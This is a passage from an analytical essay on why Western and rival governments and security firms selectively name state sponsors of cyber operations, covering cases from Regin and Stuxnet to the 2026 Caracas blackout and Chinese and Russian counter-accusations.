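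| Kaspersky | Had tracked it for years | No report |
| Symantec | Protected customers from 2013 and studied it for about a year | No report |
| Fox-IT | Analysed it at Belgacom in 2013 | No report |

Symantec, Kaspersky and F-Secure all found samples in their collections dating from 2008 or 2009, but an old sample doesn't prove that anyone understood it at the time. Most of the firms were also protecting their customers while they kept quiet. The firms withheld the knowledge that a single sophisticated spying tool was at work, and any view they had about who ran it.

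Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure said that particular customers had asked him not to discuss malware found on their networks, a reason that would apply equally to a Russian or a British tool. Fox-IT, however, said it "didn't want to interfere with NSA/GCHQ operations". That explanation depends on who the operator was, and it is the closest thing to an admission of selectivity in the public record. Fox-IT's Ronald Prins spoke more freely once others had published, and told The Intercept he was convinced that British and American intelligence services used Regin.

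Schneier guessed that no firm wanted to publish an incomplete picture of Regin, which was hard to understand because its operators had used it sparingly and built it from many separate modules. He didn't accept this as an excuse, and suspected that the firms were withholding a dozen similar stories. His explanation fits the wider pattern better than a simple bias towards the West. Kaspersky, a Russian firm with little obvious reason to protect GCHQ, had also published nothing. Security researchers had also already named and described Stuxnet and Flame, both probably American, as well as Russian and Chinese malware. According to Schneier, Symantec finally published because it knew that someone else was about to.

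### Exceptions, and how far each one goes

European governments have accused the United States of spying when their own leaders were the targets. In October 2013 Der Spiegel reported that American intelligence had monitored German chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Merkel complained to Obama by telephone, her spokesman made the complaint public, and the foreign ministry summoned the American ambassador. The White House answered that the United States was not monitoring her communications and would not do so, but did not say whether it had done so in the past. France summoned the American ambassador in 2015 after WikiLeaks published documents about spying on three French presidents. In 2021 Merkel and President Macron asked for explanations after Danish journalists reported that Denmark's military intelligence service had helped the NSA eavesdrop on European politicians.

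These protests show that the reluctance to name an ally has limits, but they came only after journalists had published the evidence, and their consequences were small. German prosecutors opened an investigation into the tapping of Merkel's phone in 2014 and closed it a year later because they could not prove the allegation in court, much as in Belgium. Rupp and Paulus's collection of official accusations starts too late to include the 2013 protest. If it had started earlier and counted phone-tapping as a cyber operation, the German row might have included an ally.

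The United States has also acted against a company from an allied country. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put Israel's NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies named. It said NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which had used it against officials, journalists and activists. The same notice listed a second Israeli firm, Candiru, for the same reason, and a Russian and a Singaporean company for trading in hacking tools. Applying the same penalty to Israeli and Russian firms was unusually even-handed. But the department did not name the governments that had done the spying, so readers could not learn from the notice whether any of them were friendly to the United States. The State Department added that it was taking no action against the countries where the companies were based.

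Private firms have exposed Western operations too, usually without naming a state. In February 2015 the Russian company Kaspersky described the Equation Group, a highly skilled hacking group whose tools had close technical links to Stuxnet. Kaspersky did not say that the group was the NSA, and left readers to draw the connection. Firms outside the Western alliance can add to what the public knows about such operations, but even they may stop short of political attribution.

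In early 2021, Google researchers published an analysis of 11 previously unknown software flaws that a single group had been exploiting, and helped to get them fixed. MIT Technology Review then reported that the hackers were Western government operatives conducting a counter-terrorism operation, which Google's work had ended. Google had not named the government or mentioned the operation's purpose. Its decision to publish caused disagreement inside the company, but users of the vulnerable software got the same protection they would have had against Russian hackers. The firms that quietly blocked Regin also protected people without telling them who had attacked them. A firm can therefore protect its users equally against all governments' hackers while publicly identifying only some of those governments.

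### What the United States said about Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Much of the city lost power. President Trump said the lights were off "due to a certain expertise we have", and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited Cyber Command and Space Command with "layering different effects". Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) noted that the American public rarely hears about its military's cyber attacks, especially those that may have disrupted civilian infrastructure.

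Neither remark confirmed that hackers had cut the power. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes other possible causes. American aircraft can jam radar and drop graphite bombs that short-circuit electrical grids, and Venezuela's grid had been failing for years. In 2019 Maduro blamed an American attack for a huge blackout that most experts traced to a fire and poor maintenance. HSToday's *U.S. Officials Confirm Cyber Role in Caracas Blackout During Maduro Raid* relayed a New York Times report from later in January, in which unnamed officials said that a cyberattack had caused the blackout during the raid. By then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*, senior officials had begun to share more about the role of cyber and electronic warfare, though many details remained classified.

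The clearest official acknowledgement came from the head of Cyber Command. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, written for a Senate committee and posted in June, Rudd (2026) praised his staff for their work "to integrate cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission in Venezuela. He did not mention the blackout or describe any target.

RUSI notes that the United States had already admitted in 2016 to using cyber operations against the Islamic State's propaganda network, and that Britain made a similar admission in 2018. The Venezuelan case goes further because the target was a state, and perhaps its civilian power supply. It also weakens any claim that the United States always hides its operations.

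The acknowledgement does little to make American accusations less selective, though. Officials acknowledged the operation to take credit for a successful raid, and they did not present it as conduct for others to judge. The same statement by Rudd accuses Russia of violating international norms and China of infiltrating American infrastructure to prepare for attack in a crisis. RUSI thinks that the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks before the raid, at least for intelligence purposes. Holding a rival's power grid at risk for years is different from supporting a raid that lasted hours, and Rudd's readers might accept that distinction, but he doesn't make the comparison. On Iran, he says that his command has strengthened the cyber defences of Israel and other partners and has given policymakers "options", without acknowledging an attack.

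Rudd also describes a one-sided disclosure policy. Cyber Command sends teams to search partner countries' networks for intruders, and carried out more than two dozen such missions in 2025. These missions often end with the publication of malware samples, which helps defenders everywhere. He says publication has the further benefit of frustrating the military and intelligence operations of authoritarian regimes, and a programme with that aim will not publish a British tool if it finds one.

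In December 2025, Maduro's government blamed the United States for a cyberattack on Venezuela's state oil company. Researchers have not confirmed the claim. The accusation might have been received more favorably if the United States usually acknowledged its operations promptly or denied false charges with evidence.

### How much a few cases can show

As far as is known, no Western government has openly named the Western state responsible for any of these five operations that became public: Stuxnet, the Belgacom hack, the Equation Group's spying, the operation that Google interrupted and Fast16. If governments publicly named the culprit in half of all the allied operations they knew about, the same rate as for rivals in the invented example above, the chance of five cases in a row without naming would be about 3 percent. The five cases are therefore strong evidence against a naming rate of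 half, but they are too few to rule out a lower one. If governments named allies one time in five, five cases in a row without naming would still occur by chance about a third of the time. It would take 14 such cases in a row to push that chance below 5 percent.

The arithmetic also wrongly assumes that the cases are independent and that nobody chose them for their outcome. The United States was probably involved in at least three of the five, so one government's habits may explain much of the result. People who write about double standards remember Stuxnet partly because nobody admitted to it. An operation that an ally quickly admitted and apologised for would be less famous. If the protests over Merkel's phone count as a sixth case, governments named an ally in one case out of six.

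The way these cases were discovered also skews the sample. Snowden's files and the tools stolen from the NSA mostly revealed American and British operations. Schneier mentions malware called the Mask that was probably Spanish, and the Dutch role in Stuxnet stayed hidden for more than a decade, but little is public about hacking by most other Western states. The cases therefore cannot show how often allies attack each other, or whether small countries would be spared embarrassment as Britain and the United States have been.

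A single case can show something about motives if the people involved explained themselves. The Belgian investigators knew who had attacked Belgacom, and according to people close to the case, prosecutors held back partly because they feared a dispute with Britain and the loss of American help. Fox-IT gave its reason itself. Poor detection therefore doesn't fully explain either decision. Judging how much the attacker's identity mattered would require knowing what Belgium would have done if the same evidence, gathered in the same way, had implicated Russia.

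## The reasons officials and companies give for staying silent

Governments seldom explain why they have not accused an ally, because the explanation would amount to an accusation. Evidence of their reasons therefore comes from general policy statements, interviews, academic work and a few candid remarks, such as Fox-IT's about Regin. Many of these reasons explain silence without justifying it. A reason justifies silence about an ally only if it would also keep the government quiet about a rival in the same circumstances.

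### How governments decide whether to speak

The fullest account of the decision is in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*. Egloff and Smeets start with what a government hopes to gain, and list six possible goals. It may want to set norms, to deter or compel the attacker, to cost the attacker time and tools, to help defenders protect themselves, to build a community of states that make attributions together, or to raise the standing of its own agencies. Four sets of considerations then make an accusation easier or harder:

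- **Intelligence:** how certain the government is, what it would lose by speaking, whether the story will come out anyway, and how valuable the attacker's tools are.
- **Severity:** who the attacker is, what it wanted and what damage it did.
- **The geopolitical situation:** relations with the attacker, and the timing.
- **What happens next:** which responses are available, how other countries will read the accusation, and whether partners will join in.

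Egloff and Smeets want governments to keep their goals consistent and judge the drawbacks case by case. They do not expect governments to publish their criteria, so outsiders cannot check whether a government applied the same ones to a friendly state.

The framework addresses alliance politics most openly under the geopolitical situation. Relations with the attacker matter, they write, because "allied governments hack into each other's networks all the time", mostly to spy. Alliances also affect other parts of the framework. A joint accusation shows the public that the accusers see the same threat, and a government that accused one of its partners would undermine that message. An agency may expose a hacking group that an ally is quietly watching, so partners have reason to consult each other before speaking.

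Of the reasons for staying silent, norm-setting contributes most to one-sided attribution. If governments follow the advice to condemn only acts that they and their close allies would not commit, their accusations will fall almost entirely on rivals, even if no official sets out to protect an ally. That would be defensible as long as they also stopped condemning rivals for acts that they or their allies would commit. Egloff and Smeets warn, however, that if governments tolerate an activity for long, other states may conclude that they accept it as legitimate.

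### Protecting sources and avoiding escalation

The accused learns from an accusation what the accuser can see. It may then change its methods or go quiet, which would deprive the accuser of a source. The Dutch revealed little about their sources when they exposed four Russian officers in 2018, because they had caught the men in the act. Egloff and Smeets think the Dutch would have found it much harder to go public in this way if they had learned of the plan from inside Russian military computers.

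Singapore's government cited secrecy in July 2018, after intruders stole 1.5 million medical records, including the prime minister's, from the health-care provider SingHealth. David Koh, the head of the national cybersecurity authority, said the attack was well planned and not the work of casual hackers, but that "operational security reasons" prevented him from saying more. In *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?*, Baram (2021) thinks the authorities probably did want to protect their sources, but also suggests that they did not want to risk trade with China, which some experts had suspected of the attack. Officials who cite secrecy may therefore also have a diplomatic motive, and the public cannot tell how much each motive counted.

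Baram describes four options for a government that has found an intruder. It can conceal the attack, admit the damage but blame something else, announce the attack without naming anyone, or name the attacker. Concealing the attack lets the government keep watching the intruder and avoid having to respond. Romanosky (2017) says in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks* that a government also has to weigh the risk of escalation and the harm to any negotiations before it accuses another state.

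Protecting sources and avoiding escalation can each justify silence in a particular case, but they don't explain why Western governments accuse rivals more often than allies. Western intelligence services presumably watch Russia and China more closely than they watch each other, so they have more sources to lose by accusing rivals. Escalation is also more dangerous with a rival than with an ally. If these were the main considerations, governments would be quieter about rivals. Protecting sources is also a weaker reason for silence in the Belgacom case, because newspapers had already printed much of the evidence.

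A better explanation comes from *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, an article on accusations by companies and other private bodies. People expect governments to follow an accusation with something stronger, such as indictments, sanctions or a cyber operation of their own, and this may discourage governments from speaking. A government that accuses Russia can add sanctions to a list that is already long. If Belgium had accused Britain, it would have had to punish a partner or be seen to do nothing. But that difference depends on who the attacker is, so it does not justify the silence.

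A government can also let others make the accusation. Defense One's *Private Companies Shouldn't Be The Ones Crying 'State-Sponsored Hack!'* (2016) pointed out that when American firms accuse foreign governments, the accusation becomes public without Washington facing the diplomatic consequences. The year before, Defence Secretary Ash Carter had praised the firms FireEye and CrowdStrike for exposing hackers. This arrangement works against rivals, but it would work against allies only if the firms were equally willing to name them.

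### Keeping allies, and having no victim at home

Openly accusing an ally puts at risk some of the intelligence, military protection and trade it supplies. Belgian prosecutors, for example, worried about losing American help against terrorism. An ally's operation can also be useful. Intelligence services spy on organisations to get the data those organisations have gathered about others, a practice they call third-party collection. A service that wants the same access has little reason to denounce a partner for taking it.

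Egloff and Smeets identify a hacking group with France's foreign intelligence service and mention that Canada's signals-intelligence agency and the Russian firm Kaspersky were both tracking it. They use the example to show that several parties often watch the same operation. It is also a case of one Western government tracing another's spying, and nothing in their account suggests that Canada accused France publicly.

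Governments have a legitimate interest in keeping an ally's help, which may save lives when it concerns terrorism. But this is the clearest case of a reason that explains silence without justifying it under the test above, because it applies only to allies. Governments could still openly defend their silence as a trade-off between candour and security, but Belgium's ministers did not try to.

Pressure from victims is also part of the explanation. In September 2021, Germany blamed Russian military intelligence for phishing attacks on its politicians by a group called Ghostwriter. Baram notes that FireEye had reported in April that the group was targeting German politicians, so silence was no longer possible. Western operations mostly harm people in countries such as Iran, and those people cannot vote Western ministers out of office.

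Stuxnet had Western victims. It infected many computers in the United States and elsewhere, and although it damaged no machinery there, Egloff and Smeets report that companies spent millions of dollars cleaning it up. Because the cost was spread over many companies, probably none of them had much reason to demand that the culprit be named. Victims may even prefer not to know who was responsible. Channel Dive, a trade news site, quotes a lawyer who advises companies to consider their insurance before blaming a foreign government, because many policies exclude acts of war.

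The absence of a victim at home cannot fully explain the silence. Belgium named nobody even though the victim, Belgacom, was Belgian, and Western governments have accused Russia and Iran on behalf of Georgia and Albania. This explanation would justify silence if governments consistently spoke only for their own citizens, whether the attacker was a rival or a friend.

### Sabotage that works only in secret

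Governments also stay silent to preserve their freedom to operate. McDade (2014), a US Navy lieutenant, concluded in the thesis *Attribution, delayed attribution and covert cyber-attack* that neither international law nor American policy requires the United States to admit to a cyber operation. Officials have long kept such operations secret because exposure would compromise the tools and methods. But McDade thought the United States was missing opportunities by never considering admission, which could show what the country is capable of, signal its intentions, deter an enemy or help to put things right afterwards. The remarks about Caracas in 2026 fit the first of these uses.

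Some sabotage has a stronger need for secrecy because it stops working once the target suspects it. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) explains why with a formal model inspired by Stuxnet. In the model, one state threatens sanctions to make another give up a project, and may also secretly sabotage the project. The target does not know its true chance of success, b, and relies on a reading of how well the work is going. This reading equals b without sabotage and falls to b/(1+γ) with it, where γ measures the strength of the distortion. The sabotage makes the target's engineers look less capable than they are without damaging anything.

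The target also does not know whether sabotage has a low or high cost for its opponent. In the equilibrium that Vićić and colleagues study, both kinds of opponent threaten sanctions, but only the low-cost kind commits sabotage. Let p be the target's estimate of the chance that its opponent does not commit sabotage. When the target sees a reading θ, it estimates its chance of success as pθ + (1−p)(1+γ)θ, which allows for the possibility that the true figure is higher. It gives up if that estimate times the project's value is less than the cost of the sanctions.

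Suppose the project is worth 100, sanctions cost 30 and sabotage halves the reading (γ = 1). If sabotage were impossible, the target would give up whenever its chance of success was below 30 percent. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it faces a saboteur, it gives up at readings below 25 percent, because 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 50 = 30. A sabotaged project that shows 25 percent really has a 50 percent chance, so the sabotage makes the target abandon projects that are as likely as not to succeed. The advantage shrinks as suspicion grows:

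| Target's estimate that it faces a saboteur | If sabotaged, it gives up when its true chance is below | If left alone, it gives up when its true chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 80 percent | 33 percent | 17 percent |
| 100 percent | 30 percent | 15 percent |

In the last row the saboteur gains nothing over a world without sabotage, and still pays for the operation. It cannot just stop, because the target would keep doubling its readings and give up only below 15 percent. Suspicion also hurts a state that never commits sabotage, because its target holds out longer. One weakness of the formula is that p stays the same whatever the reading, although a low reading should make the target more suspicious. If every true chance from 0 to 100 percent were equally likely beforehand, correcting for this would lower the 50 percent in the first row to 45 but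 would not change the conclusion.

Iran's behaviour fits the model reasonably well. Before anyone discovered Stuxnet, Iranian officials dismissed nuclear scientists over the failing centrifuges. After the discovery, they became quick to suspect sabotage. When a fire broke out at Natanz in 2020, Iran blamed Israel at once, and the Israeli defence minister replied that not every event in Iran was related to his country. After a blackout there in 2021, Iran's foreign minister said the attack would strengthen his country's position in nuclear talks. After a series of failed missile tests in North Korea, Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage, and he publicly honoured his rocket scientists. But experts disagree about whether the United States ever sabotaged those missiles, and some of Iran's suspicions may simply have been correct. Vićić and colleagues acknowledge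 that nobody can know whether Iran would have entered negotiations without Stuxnet.

In the model, an attacker has good reason to stay silent while an operation is under way, and this applies to Russia as much as to the United States. That reason is much weaker after exposure. In the view of Vićić and colleagues, once Stuxnet was public, Iran could be nearly certain that its opponents were capable of such sabotage, so an official admission would have given away little. Anonymous American officials had already acknowledged responsibility, according to War on the Rocks' *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2016). A better reason for continued silence is that an admission might have forced Iran to retaliate. Egloff and Smeets cite research on earlier covert wars in which governments controlled escalation by refusing to acknowledge what everyone knew. This reason could justify American and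 Israeli silence in the years after 2010, but it is weaker for other governments and weakens with time.

### Why American firms avoid naming Washington

Romanosky and Boudreaux (2021), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents*, observe that threat-intelligence firms based in the United States avoid openly attributing operations to the US government, although companies should find it easier than governments to speak. Romanosky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, points out that exposing a skilled hacking group brings a firm prestige and customers, and that firms face fewer restrictions than governments, such as the rules on classified information. Romanosky and Boudreaux cite the Council on Foreign Relations tracker as listing 22 incidents that the United States sponsored at least in part. They consider that a small number and say that it could have several explanations.

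The study probably included interviews. CyberSecPolitics (2019), a blog, attacked a paper that appears to be an early draft of the study, and quoted its description of interviews with 15 senior experts on four topics. The blog complained that half the paper repeated what the experts had said, which might have made a newspaper article but was not research. That is too harsh, because interviews are a reasonable way to find out what motives people in a small profession recognise, although they can't show how often firms act on those motives.

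The draft describes close personal ties between the firms and the government. It recommends that officials make more use of relationships between "former colleagues", but warns that a collaboration that is too close or too formal could backfire. The draft presents these ties as an advantage for the government, and the quoted passages do not connect them with silence about American operations. The ties could still contribute to that silence, because analysts who used to work for an intelligence agency may recognise its tools and may not want to expose former colleagues or operations they believed in. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a conference paper on how the industry describes hackers, criticises analysts who have recently left government for forgetting that they no longer work for someone who can retaliate. It also says that others avoid attribution altogether.

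Commercial ties also give companies a reason to stay silent. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations says that firms can discreetly inform federal agencies of a breach while alerting the public, and that many of them sell security services themselves. A firm that depends on a government's goodwill takes a risk if it exposes that government's operations. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, interviewed some of the largest firms about whether American companies should hold back research on spying by allied governments, and found that the firms have to be careful about how a report might affect their relations with governments around the world.

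A company has no duty to be impartial, and an American firm may reasonably stay silent to avoid wrecking a counter-terrorism operation. A Chinese firm could say the same about Chinese operations. But anyone who accepts this excuse can't treat the firms' reports as a neutral sample of who hacks whom.

### Lewis's case that Western operations are different

All the reasons so far depend on the assumption that the Western operation was comparable to what rivals do. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) denies this. Lewis, a specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was answering critics who wrote after the New York Times reported on the operation, including Jason Healey, whose title compared the United States to an arsonist calling for better fire codes.

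Lewis argues that Russia and China use private hackers as proxies, letting them attack foreigners as long as they leave domestic targets alone and help the state when asked. He says Russian proxies concentrated on financial crime and Chinese ones on industrial espionage, whereas the United States and its allies did not use proxies for financial crime and the United States did not steal industrial secrets. He also defends Stuxnet, arguing that its designers took care to avoid collateral damage, that it killed nobody, and that it was preferable to an air strike. Because Iran had broken its nuclear commitments and threatened its neighbours, he considers covert action a legitimate middle course between giving in and going to war. He regrets only that the operation came to light too early.

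The distinction over industrial espionage is real. If the American claim about its own conduct is true, the distinction gives the 2014 indictment of Chinese officers a basis that does not depend on who the accused were. But it does not cover Stuxnet, which was sabotage. Lewis writes that no state had yet carried out a physically damaging cyber attack on the United States or its allies. By his own account, then, the West had by 2012 done something to Iran that its rivals had not done to the West. He also says that American, Russian and Chinese doctrine all provide for attacks on critical infrastructure, and that states will use new technologies as they have always used them. These statements fit the view that Western and rival operations differ in purpose or degree better than the view that they differ in kind.

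His defence also includes the claim that Stuxnet caused no collateral damage, but companies spent millions removing it. He says that the United States has never used covert force against a democracy, but the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president in 1954.

Later events have strengthened one of Lewis's points. NotPetya, for which Western governments blame Russia, damaged businesses far beyond Ukraine, whereas Stuxnet damaged machinery only in Iran. A government could judge anyone's operations by how carefully they limit harm, and one that believes Stuxnet met that standard could say so publicly, as Lewis did. His argument is a reason not to condemn the operation, but it doesn't justify refusing to say who carried it out.

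### Whether espionage needs an excuse

Defenders of the silence have a simpler argument for the hack of Belgacom and the tapping of Merkel's phone. International law has few rules on peacetime espionage, and if spying on an ally breaks no international rule, a government that fails to denounce it has not overlooked a violation.

If applied evenly, the argument would rule out many accusations against rivals, including those over the SolarWinds campaign. Egloff and Smeets conclude more narrowly that a state does not have to accept being spied on, but that espionage is a poor case for a government to use when explaining which conduct in cyberspace is illegitimate. A government can still name a spy for other reasons. Anne Neuberger, who ran the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in 2020 that her agency had blamed Russian military intelligence for exploiting a software flaw because administrators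 fix a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. That is a sound reason for naming Russia, and it would have justified telling network owners about Regin too.

The law is also less clear than the argument assumes. Egloff and Smeets say that the attempted hack of the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague violated international law protecting diplomatic institutions, and that much political espionage violates the same principle. GCHQ's access to NATO and EU communications through Belgacom might raise similar questions. Lewis himself calls the line between espionage and attack in cyberspace "very thin", because anyone with enough control of a network to steal from it can often disrupt it. A government that finds Chinese hackers in its power grid therefore has good reason to object before it knows what they intend. By the same reasoning, Belgium had grounds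 to object to the intrusion into Belgacom's network, even if the British only meant to listen.

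## How China and Russia accuse in return

China and Russia are not allied with the United States or Britain, so the reasons that kept Belgium quiet do not apply to them. But for years they did little more than deny Western accusations. Since 2020 Chinese companies and agencies have publicly blamed American intelligence for a series of hacking cases, and in 2023 Russia's security service did the same. These accusers usually publish less evidence than American prosecutors do, and they too are selective about whom they blame.

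### China starts to name culprits

As late as March 2022, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies wrote that the Chinese government had never made a public attribution of its own, except when it condemned American surveillance after the Snowden leaks. His essay is one of six in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint study by his institute and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. The Chinese participants said China held back because it was worse than the United States at tracing attacks and did not want to make claims it could not support.

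Chinese companies had already become less restrained. In March 2020 the security firm 360 accused the CIA of hacking Chinese targets since 2008. In September 2022 a government body, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, joined 360 in accusing the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defence research. They listed 41 hacking tools, several of which shared names with tools in the NSA files that leaked in 2016 and 2017. The match is only weak evidence that the NSA was responsible, because anyone could study or reuse those tools after the leak.

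Chinese authorities also began to copy the American practice of accusing individuals. In April 2025 police in Harbin announced they were seeking three alleged NSA employees over attacks on the Asian Winter Games. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, repeats an official count of more than 270,000 overseas attacks on the Games' information systems. That number is poor evidence of a state operation, since such counts can include the automated probing that any public network receives.

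The accusation that Beijing now cites most often came on 19 October 2025, when the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, said that the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center. The center generates the country's standard time and supplies it to telecoms, banks, power companies and the armed forces. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry alleged that in 2022 the NSA stole data from the phones of the center's staff through flaws in an unnamed foreign brand's messaging service. In 2023 and 2024 the NSA allegedly used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" on the center's networks and tried to get into a key timing system. The ministry said it had evidence but included none in its WeChat post.

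Accounts of what China published elsewhere conflict. According to Efficient Ops' *NSA‑Backed Attack on China’s Time‑keeping Center*, a post on a technology blog, China's national computer emergency team published a technical report that named malware such as Back_eleven and New_Dsz_Implant, dated the attackers' steps and listed internet addresses. Rescana, a security company, wrote that nobody had released malware samples or network indicators. Internet addresses are network indicators, so the accounts contradict each other, though Rescana may have written before the team published its report. Even if the blog post is right, outsiders got descriptions of the malware but not the files, so they could not test the claim that it was the NSA's. Rescana had medium confidence in the attribution, based mainly on the choice of target and the similarity to known NSA methods.

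### What SentinelOne found missing

*China's cyber revenge* (2024), by the American firm SentinelOne, is the best-known criticism of Chinese accusations. SentinelOne contrasted them with Western reports, whose credibility rests on technical detail. It found that Chinese reports up to 2023 had recycled old, leaked American intelligence documents. After mid-2023, in SentinelOne's view, Beijing stopped pretending to offer technical proof and just released allegations through state media. Some Chinese companies also coordinated the timing of their reports with government agencies and state media.

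Dakota Cary, a consultant at SentinelOne, said in Dark Reading's *China's Dogged Campaign to Portray Itself as Victim of US Hacking* that Beijing hopes to change world opinion about Chinese hacking by presenting China as a victim. He is probably right about the aim, but China may also be a victim. The Snowden files and the leaked tools are good evidence that the NSA hacks foreign networks on a large scale, and China is an obvious target.

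SentinelOne is an American company judging accusations against America, and it competes with Chinese security firms. But its researchers also found signs that Fast16 was American, so they do not simply protect Washington. SentinelOne judged claims by Chinese security firms and by the Ministry of State Security against the reports of Western companies. That standard is fair to the firms but harsh on the ministry, because Western ministers also withhold evidence. When Tom Bossert blamed North Korea for WannaCry, he asked the public to trust classified material, much as the ministry did in 2025. However, Microsoft and other firms had traced WannaCry to North Korean hackers, whereas the Chinese claim about the Time Service Center has no comparable outside support.

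### Russia's claim about Apple phones

On 1 June 2023 Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB, said that American intelligence had infected several thousand iPhones, including phones registered to foreign embassies in Russia. It also accused Apple of helping the NSA. The FSB published no technical evidence, and Apple denied ever building a back door for any government.

The same day, the Russian firm Kaspersky reported that someone had infected its own employees' iPhones. The attackers sent an invisible message whose malicious attachment took over the phone without the owner touching anything. Russia's computer emergency team said the technical traces in the two cases matched. Kaspersky published far more detail than the FSB. Apple fixed the flaws and credited the firm's researchers. In December 2023 Kaspersky showed that the attackers had combined four previously unknown flaws, one of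 which relied on an undocumented feature of Apple's chips.

There is therefore little doubt that a highly skilled group was spying on iPhones in Russia. But Kaspersky declined to say which state was responsible, as it had with the Equation Group. The operation's cost and skill suggest a government, and the choice of victims fits the United States, but neither is proof. The charge against Apple is weaker still, and here the FSB clearly claimed more about a rival than its evidence allowed. It offered only a flaw in Apple's product, which is not evidence that Apple put the flaw there for spies.

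Moscow also overlooks some conduct by its partners. In 2022 Western security firms reported that Chinese hackers had targeted Russian defence research institutes, and the Russian government did not publicly accuse China. The firms may be wrong, and Moscow may have complained in private, but this looks like the same omission that Western governments make. China's accusations extend somewhat beyond the United States, since Chinese outlets have also blamed hackers from India, but India is a rival too. The security firm 360 says it has identified 60 foreign hacking groups, yet the cases it described to the Global Times in 2026 were attacks it attributed to North American groups.

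### What each side thinks accusations are for

The Carnegie and Shanghai study shows that American and Chinese experts disagree about the purpose of public accusations as well as about their truth. Jon Bateman, a Carnegie researcher, set out the American reasons. Officials mostly talk about deterrence, which was also the most common explanation among the professionals whom Romanosky and Boudreaux surveyed. Bateman distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. One is meant to change a government's policy, and most American experts doubt that naming alone can do it. The other is aimed at individual hackers, who may lose the chance to travel or work for legitimate companies, and at their units, which may have to change tools and investigate how they were caught. His other reasons largely match the goals that Egloff and Smeets list, but he adds that an accusation can satisfy voters who want a response.

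Bateman notes that American statements often call an operation "irresponsible" or "destabilizing" without alleging that it broke a particular rule. He suggests one reason is that the US government may not be ready to give up similar operations. In 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in the theft of personnel records from a US government agency, and added that the United States would not have hesitated if it had had the same opportunity.

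According to Lu, Beijing is puzzled that the United States accuses others of intelligence work that it has never renounced itself. He points out that Washington has never admitted responsibility for Stuxnet. In his account, Chinese officials see three American motives that interfere with one another: setting norms, preparing the ground for indictments and sanctions, and domestic politics. They want an agreement that bars both countries from hacking each other. Because Washington will not sign one, they conclude that it wants to limit Chinese operations and keep its own freedom to act. They also see public accusation as coercion, since Washington could have raised the matter privately.

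Lu weakens his case by mixing government accusations with those in the press. His main example of a bad accusation is a 2018 Bloomberg story about Chinese spy hardware in Supermicro computers, a claim the US government did not make. Apple, one of the companies concerned, told Congress the story was false. Bateman looked for official American attributions that later proved wrong and found none. He acknowledged that he could not be certain without classified files, and that in 2020 the Trump administration had misrepresented China's criticism of American policy as an effort to stop the president's re-election.

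Fan Yang, a law scholar at Xiamen University, argues that more serious accusations require stronger evidence. He describes four standards of proof international courts have used, from a plausible claim to proof beyond reasonable doubt. For public accusations he recommends the third, "clear and convincing" evidence, with enough detail for others to cross-check. He also wants accusers to consult the accused confidentially before going public. The United States and Britain hold that international law does not oblige them to disclose evidence, while China and Russia have argued since 2015 that accusations must be substantiated.

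Many American accusations fall short of Fan's standard. So does the Ministry of State Security's post of October 2025, in which the ministry said it had evidence that the NSA had attacked the Time Service Center but did not publish that evidence. China therefore asks more of its accusers than it did of itself. By Beijing's own rule, the post was an over-accusation, even if the NSA did carry out the attack.

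### The exchange of August 2026

On 26 August 2026 American authorities announced that they had seized internet domains used by Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) identified the hackers as a group called QTFY, employed by a technology company in Nanjing, and listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the victims. The group's QScan tool searched the internet for poorly protected devices and infected thousands of them. Its QTRouter tool passed the hackers' traffic through those devices, so that an attack seemed to come from another country or even from somewhere near the target.

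Tom's Hardware's *US Justice Department seizes domains it says Chinese state-sponsored hackers used* summarises the FBI's investigation, which began in 2019 with a break-in at NASA. Agents traced the break-in to two Gmail accounts and a Chinese phone number. A hosting company had sent complaints about abuse of its servers to the hackers' email addresses. Between 2022 and 2024 the group bought the three seized domains through PayPal. ETV Bharat's *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Network Behind Breaches At NASA And The Senate* (2026) reported that the FBI and the NSA also issued an advisory with technical details that other organisations could use to check their own networks.

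This is much more evidence than the Ministry of State Security had offered. The accounts, the phone number and the payments help establish who ran the tools, but the link to the Chinese government rests on the claim that the ministry and the Chinese army were among the group's paying customers. The targets make that plausible, because ordinary criminals have little use for NASA's or the Senate's files. But a customer does not necessarily order each break-in. Fan's essay explains that the International Court of Justice holds a state responsible for outsiders only if it had "effective control" of what they did, and payment alone might not meet that test.

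The next day Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the American statement lacked evidence, called the United States the world's largest "hacking empire" and accused it of double standards. He also said the NSA had attacked the Time Service Center in preparation for large-scale sabotage, and complained that Washington had never responded. In the published accounts of the briefing, he did not discuss the Nanjing company, the phone number or the alleged customers.

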